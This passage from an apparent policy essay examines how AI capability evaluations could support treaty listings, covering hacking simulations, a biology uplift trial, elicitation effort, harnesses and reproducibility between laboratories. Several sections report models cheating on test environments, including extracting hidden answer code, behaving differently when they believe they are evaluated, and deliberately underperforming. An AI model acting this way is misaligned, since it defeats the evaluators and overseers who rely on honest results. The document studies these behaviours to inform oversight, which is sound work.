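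Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is safe, since a model with some of the necessary skills might pick up the rest from material a user supplies. Karnofsky's method seems sound for models that fall far short, and a treaty could use it to exempt weak models in bulk. But developers would mostly seek individual exemptions for strong models close to the threshold, where a model's failure on a test is least informative. An exemption would also have to lapse with each new version, or what happened with Cooling Tower could happen again.

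### From a simulated network to a real one

A model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. Barnett and Thiergart argue that real tasks do not come from that set, so evaluators have to assume that their test questions are a good stand-in for real tasks.

The Last Ones is a stand-in for attacks on badly run networks. AISI built a route through it for the model to find, left out active defenders and much of the usual security software, and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, vulnerable and weakly defended company systems once it had access. It could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

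In December 2026 the institute published results from a more demanding simulation, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls and no deliberate route through the network. The models start without login details and have to gain administrative control of the computers in a fictional company's research division. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while an infrastructure problem cut one more short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is above about 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and above about 76% for GPT-6 Astra.

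The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair if the findings are read as evidence about an attacker who is already partly inside the network, because a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. AISI plans to test attacks from both starting positions, outside and partly inside, in the next version.

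Results from other evaluators make it less likely that the models are merely good at AISI's simulations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on a different set of tasks, some of them on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. Irregular and AISI agree on which model is stronger, which supports the claim that the scores reflect a general ability. Irregular's difficulty scale looks less reliable, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

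Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the intrusion. On a real network, defenders may throw an attacker out within minutes of an alarm. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15 hours, so it would have had to stay unnoticed or keep finding ways back in. Zero Energy was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Some omissions made it harder to attack than a real network, because it lacked the old, neglected machines that most companies have somewhere.

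Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Help Net Security reported that he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That judgement draws on the NCSC's knowledge of how British organisations protect themselves, which no evaluation of a model can supply.

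How much this gap matters depends on the schedule's wording. The Zero Energy runs would be close to direct evidence for an entry on autonomous network intrusion that did not mention defenders, but they would not settle whether a model met the entry if the parties added "against an active security team".

### From a capable model to a capable person

An AI agent can carry out a network attack entirely by computer, but a person has to do the physical work of making a pathogen. A proposal to list help with biological weapons would therefore have to show uplift, meaning that people can do more with the AI's help than without it. A good test score can be badly misleading as evidence of uplift.

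Leading models outperform experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do the laboratory work itself. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

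The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last weeks. They ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers chose in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed them, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

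The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a post-hoc (unplanned) analysis and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Their model gave a 95% probability that the true ratio was between 0.74 and 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the individual steps. This is a reasonable sign of modest help, though weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

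Several things may explain why the models' knowledge did not carry over. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks, and a beginner may not be able to spot these errors. Participants may also have been poor at getting good answers from the models, although those who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

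At a conference of the parties, one side could cite the 5.2% as proof that AI gives no uplift and the other could cite the 1.42 as proof that it does, but both would be overstating the result. The trial most weakens a proposal that relies on written tests alone. It does not set an upper bound on uplift for later models or better-trained users, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. The models they tested were several generations old by late 2026.

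### From use to harm across borders

Even an ability that people can readily use may not justify a global control. Karnofsky suggests that a capability should trigger costly safeguards only if there is a plausible account of how it would lead to disaster. As a rough guide, he looks for a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, after allowing for how defenders would respond. If AI made fraud much easier, for example, banks would spend more on detecting it after the first incidents, and the losses might be bearable. Karnofsky concedes that such estimates will never be rigorous and will require judgement.

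None of those figures can come from testing a model. The proposer would need to know how many groups want to attack, how many targets are vulnerable and what a successful attack costs the victim. The comparison with existing threats is especially easy to get wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in the autumn of 2026 involved no new weaknesses, and the tools did only what ordinary attackers could already do. But the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. An evaluation that tests only whether a model can break in would miss that change, so a proposer should also report how much time and money each successful attack took.

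Showing that the harm crosses borders should be easier than it was for brominated dioxins, because a criminal can rent a model in one country and attack a hospital in another, and no one has to estimate how far a chemical drifts. It is harder to establish whether defenders, who can use the same models, gain as much as attackers. AISI tested only the attacker's side, so a state that wanted to prove a net increase in harm would also need evidence on how quickly organisations find and repair their weaknesses. The NCSC was still urging them to do this within hours rather than days.

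## How much does a result depend on the testers' effort and the model's cooperation?

All four claims behind a listing proposal are based on a score that testers can change substantially, often without modifying the model. GPT-4 Turbo's jump on the buffer overflow test was an early example. Evaluators have since measured similar effects in much stronger models.

A score depends on the model, the tasks and the effort testers put into eliciting the model's capabilities. Many evaluators publish a single score. A reader who doesn't know how much effort the testers made can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a short test.

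### Six ways to raise a score

Prompting takes the least effort. A model may fail because it misreads the required format, stops to ask permission or ends the task too early, and clearer instructions can prevent all three. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's researchers had their software respond to each submission by inviting the model to improve it or try something quite different.

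A better harness helps, for example by letting the model run code to check a guess before relying on it. On a long task, the record of the model's work outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, so the harness has to shorten it. It can delete the oldest material or have the model summarise that material, and developers call this summarising compaction.

Extra attempts help because runs differ, and because a model can learn from a rejected answer. AISI tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Repeated submissions raised the share of questions solved by 9 percentage points when the models got no feedback, and by 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was right.

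A larger computing budget, usually a higher limit on tokens, gives a model room to explore, backtrack and check its work.

Evaluators can train the model further on worked examples of the task, which adjusts its weights and can bring out skills that no prompt elicits.

Testers can also switch the safeguards off, though they normally need the developer's help. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the finished model and a "railfree" version.

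These factors depend on one another. A very large token budget helps little if the harness keeps discarding the model's reasoning, which is roughly what happened on a well-known set of puzzle games.

### Two tests of general ability

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. It measures general ability and would not be evidence for listing anything. But the nonprofit behind it has documented the effect of the harness unusually well.

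*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize tested the model in two ways in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long records. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

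Money does not explain the gap, because the 62.7% score cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% score about $19,000. The amount of reasoning the testers allowed does not explain it either. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness. A treaty that defined effort only in dollars or tokens would have missed the choice of harness, which mattered most here.

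OpenAI had already criticized the Standard approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to figure out the game again each time. With retained reasoning and compaction, OpenAI reported, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

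OpenAI wanted a higher score, so it had an incentive to find those settings and publish them. Under a treaty, a developer would want a lower score. If it knew how to triple its model's score on a hacking test, it might say nothing, and outside testers might never find out. OpenAI did give METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness, so cooperation is possible, but a treaty would have to require it.

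People also repeat scores without the test conditions. Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that TNW's launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

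A mathematics benchmark isolates the effect of budget and repeated attempts somewhat better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A model has to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Epoch AI gave each model one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

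Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various agent setups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at least once. Each solution to the three additional problems cost at least $363, so the official spending limit would have cut them all off. The whole effort used more than $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

Epoch AI still gives Astra's score as 3%, because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol. But those attempts make the official result more credible. Of the two problems it officially solved, Astra solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, so neither success was luck. The extra attempts also suggest that more effort can raise a score only so far, since Epoch AI tried most of the remaining problems two to five times without success.

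### Hacking and biology

The closest equivalent for a dangerous capability comes from AISI and Irregular, which each reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. If *b* is the budget, *b*₀ a starting budget and *c* the gain per doubling, then

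S(*b*) ≈ S(*b*₀) + *c* log₂(*b*/*b*₀).

This formula can hold only over a limited range, since no model succeeds more than 100% of the time. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the budget, so *c* is about 5.4 percentage points. Suppose a treaty set its threshold at 20%. The model would reach it at about 14 million tokens, according to the formula. Testers who stopped at 10 million would report about 17.5% and those who stopped at 20 million would report about 23%, so they would reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

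In the actual tests, about 8% of AISI's tasks yielded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect of the token budget as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the horizon of the best models on AISI's hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which AISI had said in May was 12 hours. But a larger budget almost certainly extends the horizon, because longer tasks take more tokens. A tight limit therefore cuts off the long attacks that would matter most for a treaty. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

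Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older ones. A limit that was adequate for testing last year's models may therefore understate what this year's models can do, even if the test stays the same.

However, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a substantially larger token budget made a negligible difference to one model's performance on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks. Its experiments used limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a 50-million-token budget, but AISI agrees that many models used to stop improving early as the budget grew. A few months later, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, though more for some models than others.

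*Beyond Success Rate* also tested defence, in an exercise where AI agents used security logs to investigate attacks. Runs that cost more did not necessarily score higher. The extra spending often went on more searches after the agent had already missed the key clue. One exercise can't settle how attack and defence compare in general, but a proposing state that cites a high-budget attack score as evidence of net harm should also report how defensive agents perform on the same budget.

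Comparable measurements are scarce for biology. The closest are probably those on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that graders mark against criteria written by doctors. In AISI's experiments, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Allowing repeated submissions added about 14 points, but that figure is based on the best answer a model gave. The models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who couldn't tell which was better would lose some of the gain.

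AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit. A model can't check its advice about growing a virus until someone does the laboratory work. Token budgets will therefore probably matter less in biology than in hacking, and the testers' time and expertise will matter more. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra before release and narrowed its assessment, NPR reported. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

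### When the model cheats

A model's own behavior can also change its score, and cheating usually raises it. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon at 50% reliability. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same type of harness.

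The estimate then depended on what to do with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts the suite |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond competing models, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities.

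If a schedule covered models with a horizon above 40 hours, one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall outside the treaty on the first row's result and inside it on the other two. Treating cheating as failure is right for a mathematics test but could be badly wrong for network intrusion. A model that breaks into the scoring system has not completed the task, but it has broken into a computer system, and that may be the ability the parties want to list. Evaluators should set the scoring rule before the first run and report cheating attempts separately so that the parties can see what the model did.

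METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the model's conduct can depend partly on the testers' effort.

### When the model knows it is being tested

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI to test models for covert misbehaviour such as lying and sabotage. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) also reports how often models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. Two released models, o3 and o4-mini, did so in 2.3% and 0.9% of samples. The rate rose from 2.0% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run. The run used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

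That increase came from one experimental run, and the measure counts only what a model writes down. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and models that did mention a test often misjudged its purpose. Still, OpenAI later found that this kind of reasoning also increased during capabilities training in newer models.

o3 also took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being evaluated, and the researchers showed with counterfactual tests that this reasoning was a cause of the reduction. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that the company is losing the ability to evaluate models when they believe nobody is watching.

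These findings concern how a model chooses to behave, whereas a capability evaluation measures what it can do. A model that takes over the server while knowing it is in a simulation has still shown that it can do so. Awareness makes a capability result less reliable only if the model responds by holding back. Apollo Research did see models sandbag, in situations its researchers had designed to make covert behaviour useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue any very long-term goal.

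*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that a developer puts into a model from sandbagging that emerges from what the model has learned. Researchers put the first kind into models so they can study it. A delegate at a conference of the parties would probably worry more about that kind than the second, because a company or its government could use it to avoid a designation.

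Testers currently have trouble catching models that deliberately underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, two of which deliberately underperformed on some evaluations. A second team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. A coin toss for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

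*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect partly because it means performing below a true ability that testers may not know. In the paper's experiment, a model first answers harmless questions asked plainly, which sets a baseline. It then answers the same questions with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous capability evaluation. Only questions the model answered correctly the first time count, so a drop in the second round is a possible sign of sandbagging.

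For a treaty, though, detecting sandbagging may matter less than recovering the hidden capability. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, which made the method a poor way to tell the two apart. But the parties need to know what the model can do, and a higher score after training shows that whether or not the earlier score was deliberately low.

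Training on demonstrations has limits as a remedy for sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models, which a team had trained to underperform, may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag without being trained to. The demonstrations also have to come from the same kind of task, since training on other tasks did not work. And as Barnett and Thiergart argue, nobody can demonstrate an attack that no human has thought of.

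Sandbagging can only lower a score, so it mainly undermines claims for an exemption. Cheating raises a score and can make a proposer's case look stronger than it is.

### Pinning the effort down

A fixed elicitation protocol would stop each side from choosing the level of effort that suits it. Epoch AI's benchmark is close to a template for this, since it sets the number of attempts, the budget and the time limit in advance and publishes the harness. AISI's researchers add a useful safeguard against luck by counting a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two runs.

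A common protocol can still suit some models badly, as ARC Prize's Standard harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also becomes outdated as newer models make better use of tools and budgets. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labeled results from both of its harnesses, and a treaty could adopt the same practice. One run would use the common protocol to allow comparisons between models, and a second would use the best settings that anyone, including the developer, could find. For a capability-class listing, the higher result should count, provided the testers kept full logs.

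Testers would also have to state their budget and a rule for stopping. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which more computing no longer brings new tasks within a model's reach. Its researchers measure whether a score has levelled off by looking at the last doubling of the budget. If B is the final budget, then

*g* = [S(B) − S(B/2)] / log₁₀2

is the rate of improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat growth as weak when *g* is below 1. If success rose from 40% at 25 million tokens to 42% at 50 million, *g* would be about 6.6, and the testers should have kept going. On AISI's suite of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still above the cut-off at 50 million tokens.

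A cut-off of *g* = 1 would be too sensitive to small differences to serve as a legal rule. AISI ran each of the 71 tasks five times per model, and with 355 runs, two extra successes in the last doubling are enough to push *g* above 1. A treaty would need a coarser rule or many more runs. Curves can also flatten for different reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could not get far, while the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. A better harness might make either curve rise again.

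A challenge period would deal with that directly by giving other laboratories and states a set time to produce a higher score before the conference relied on a low one. OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 was in effect such a challenge, and anyone could examine it because the games it used were public. Open problems attract challengers too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. The solutions came from various sources and don't measure what Astra could do, but they show how much a few motivated outsiders can add in two months.

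Anyone challenging a hacking or biology score would need access to the model, and probably to tasks that the evaluators keep secret. If only a few people could get that access, the absence of a successful challenge would mean little. Challengers would also need more than four business days to do real work.

The remaining proposal is to add a safety margin by setting the treaty's threshold well below the level that worries the parties, to allow for capabilities the testers failed to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody knows how large the margin should be, and that a warning sign may appear at the same time as the danger. Measurements support their objection. A larger token budget alone multiplied the time horizon of AISI's best models by seven but barely raised scores on HealthBench. A sevenfold margin for every capability would cover many harmless models, and it might still be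 too small for a test with an unsuitable harness. Margins would work better if the parties set them separately for each capability, using measured curves of performance against testing effort, and revised them as the curves changed.

### Effort that no attacker could match

Developers could fairly object if testers put in unlimited effort. With enough money, specialist engineers, extra training and no safeguards, a laboratory might get a result that hardly any criminal could repeat. Controls based on that result would restrict a useful product because of a hypothetical user. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, the relevant ability is what people can get out of a model, not its full potential.

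In hacking, the size of the budget is a weak reason to call a test unrealistic. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular proposes judging realism by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A task that a model solves once in 20 runs at $10 each costs $200 per success, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Testers can also use this measure to decide when to stop, because it tends to fall as the budget grows and then rise once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong.

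Other kinds of help are harder to justify. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained most when the software told them whether they were right, but someone who needs the answer to a hard question doesn't get that feedback. An intruder does, for example by seeing whether a stolen password works. Retraining a model generally requires its weights or a service from the developer, so a result that depends on retraining shows what a thief, a government or the company itself could do.

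AISI's researchers suggest using performance at high budgets to estimate what well-funded attackers could achieve, and performance at low budgets to estimate how many other people could do the same. A schedule entry could specify the attacker's resources, for example spending of less than $1,000 per success and no access to the weights. AISI expects more people to be able to afford large token budgets as token prices fall, so an entry with a fixed dollar limit would gradually cover more models without a vote to amend it.

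## Would another laboratory get the same result?

Even if a protocol specifies how much effort testers must make, a delegate still has to rely on whoever ran the test. Scientists usually address this by having someone else repeat the work, but people use "repeat" for three different checks.

A second team can rerun the original code on the original records. If it gets the published number, the calculation matches the files, but the rerun will also have repeated any mistake in the code. A more demanding check, and the proper test of reproducibility, is for a second laboratory to carry out the test itself, using the written method and the same model. A laboratory can also design a different test and see whether it supports the same conclusion, which can reasonably be called corroboration. Irregular in effect did this when its own hacking tasks put GPT-6 Astra ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, as AISI's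 simulation had.

Listing a capability class mainly requires corroboration, because the exact success rate hardly matters. But designating a model can depend on that rate, so it requires reproducibility, which is harder to get.

### What a second laboratory has to match

| What varies | How two laboratories can end up apart |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | One product name can cover several versions, and hosting companies may run the same weights at lower numerical precision |
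| Harness | The laboratories give the model different tools, memory or limits |
| Sampling | A model chooses its words partly at random, to a degree that a setting called temperature controls |
| Task selection | The laboratories draw different tasks from a larger set, or discard different ones as faulty |
| Human baseline | Where a score compares the model with people, it depends on whom the laboratory hired and how fast they worked |
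| Grader | Human or AI judges disagree, or a scoring program misreads a correct answer |

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that such differences make it hard to compare any two scores on the same benchmark. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI compared four popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that the default temperature was 0 in one, 0.5 in another and 1 in a third. In tests, one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

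### The joint testing exercises

Governments have tried to find out how well their own testers agree. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* links the change of name to a new focus on the science of evaluation.

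In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran a pilot in which each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes conditions that were about as easy as possible, with public benchmarks, weekly meetings and no secrets to protect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test.

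The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to different limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, up from 89.9%. If its institute had been the only one to run the test, the lower score might well have gone uncorrected.

The three institutes got different scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. None of them had made a mistake, so debugging couldn't close the gap. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 on a scale that combines two kinds of accuracy. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. The institutes reported a range of scores across prompting strategies, which is good research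 practice, but a treaty threshold would have to specify which strategy counts.

Later exercises involved more institutes but provided less evidence about whether their results agree. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the multilingual exercise of early 2025, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform. Other members annotated and analysed the answers in their own languages, and the joint report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), devotes much of its length to those analyses. Across all three exercises, the lead institutes ran the models, while Kenya and Canada had no documented runs, so a joint report by ten institutes doesn't amount to ten separate measurements.

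The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, and the United States did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking strand in which Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. The three institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then varied different settings, to divide the work. The published results compare settings and models rather than institutes, so they give no estimate of how much three laboratories' results would differ under identical conditions.

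Chance affects results even within a single laboratory. On roughly half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Uncertainty about the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

A second laboratory running the same files would have reproduced some faults in the tests and arrived at the same score, which was too low. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as encrypt.txt when it was encrypt.py, and this error caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search also found signs of problems with the simulated machine in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's.

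The report on the exercise also contradicts itself, which should worry anyone relying on summaries. Its statistical analysis found that model E did worse at higher temperatures and model F did not change, but its list of key findings swaps the two models. The detailed results support the statistical analysis, since E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperature settings.

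In the other strand, which covered fraud and leaks of private information, Singapore again ran the main tests. Two AI models and a group of human annotators judged from the same transcripts whether the agents had behaved safely. The AI judges disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, with the highest rates in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If all the disagreements ran in one direction, a 15% rate would shift a score by 15 points, and here the AI judges mostly erred by being too lenient. People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name counts as harm. A network test in which the agent must find a hidden code avoids most of this disagreement, but tests of fraud or of advice about pathogens usually can't.

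Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise.

### One model, two published scores

Outside the network, a disagreement can remain unexplained. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it claimed a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the gap to different settings but could not find out which ones, because those who publish such scores often do not report the prompt or the temperature. With a threshold of 60%, the treaty would have covered the model based on Anthropic's score but not on Epoch AI's.

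A more recent attempt to reproduce a result succeeded, even though the parties had less reason to trust each other. In 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI ran the model on servers it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. This ruled out the objection that CAISI had set the model up badly. China could still dispute CAISI's wider conclusion that leading Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months, because that conclusion also rests on tests for which CAISI chose the agent software and budgets.

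### The same runs, a shorter horizon

Scores can also change after testing is over. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it calculates time horizons. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although the models had not changed and no tasks had been rerun.

METR fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, the chance that the model succeeds is

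P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting software had been penalising large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed at most tasks in the suite, so the data say little about where their curves cross 50%, and a flatter curve crosses later. For weak models the same mistake tended to make the 50% horizon too short.

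A second team that reran METR's code in February would have got the same wrong number. METR publishes its raw data as well as its analysis code, so the team could also have fitted its own curve, which might have caught the problem. METR mentions one outsider, Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a different kind of curve.

The corrected figures still depend heavily on defensible choices. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public tasks about AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' horizons by as much as 35%. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, because the curve no longer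 had to fit a few careless failures on easy tasks. Better results on easy tasks would therefore have moved the model below a treaty threshold of 10 hours.

The human times are rough too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its skilled contractors fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where no contractor finished a task, a researcher estimated its length, and METR estimates that 80% of those figures fall within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Another laboratory using its own tasks and contractors could do everything properly and still publish a horizon half or twice as long as METR's.

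### Five laboratories and a 50% threshold

In an invented example, a treaty designates any model that succeeds more than half the time. Five laboratories test one model by the same written method, with 20 attempts each, and find success rates of 20%, 35%, 40%, 55% and 60%. The model would be designated based on the results from two of the laboratories, but not based on those from the other three.

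Chemists and engineers who compare laboratories use a rule that the international standard ISO 5725 sets out:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + within-laboratory variance.

The average of the five results is 42%. The squared distances from that average add up to 1,030, and dividing by four, one less than the number of laboratories, gives a variance of about 257 squared percentage points. Part of this variance is due to chance, because each laboratory made only 20 attempts. For a success rate of *p* percent, 20 attempts have a sampling variance of *p*(100 − *p*)/20, which is 80 for the lowest result and between 114 and 124 for the others, or about 111 on average. Subtracting that leaves about 146, and its square root, about 12 percentage points, is the spread that would remain between the laboratories if each made unlimited attempts.

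A laboratory working alone would see only its own sampling noise, about 11 points (the square root of 111). The real uncertainty in its result is about 16 points (the square root of 257), so a confidence interval that leaves out the variation between laboratories will be too narrow.

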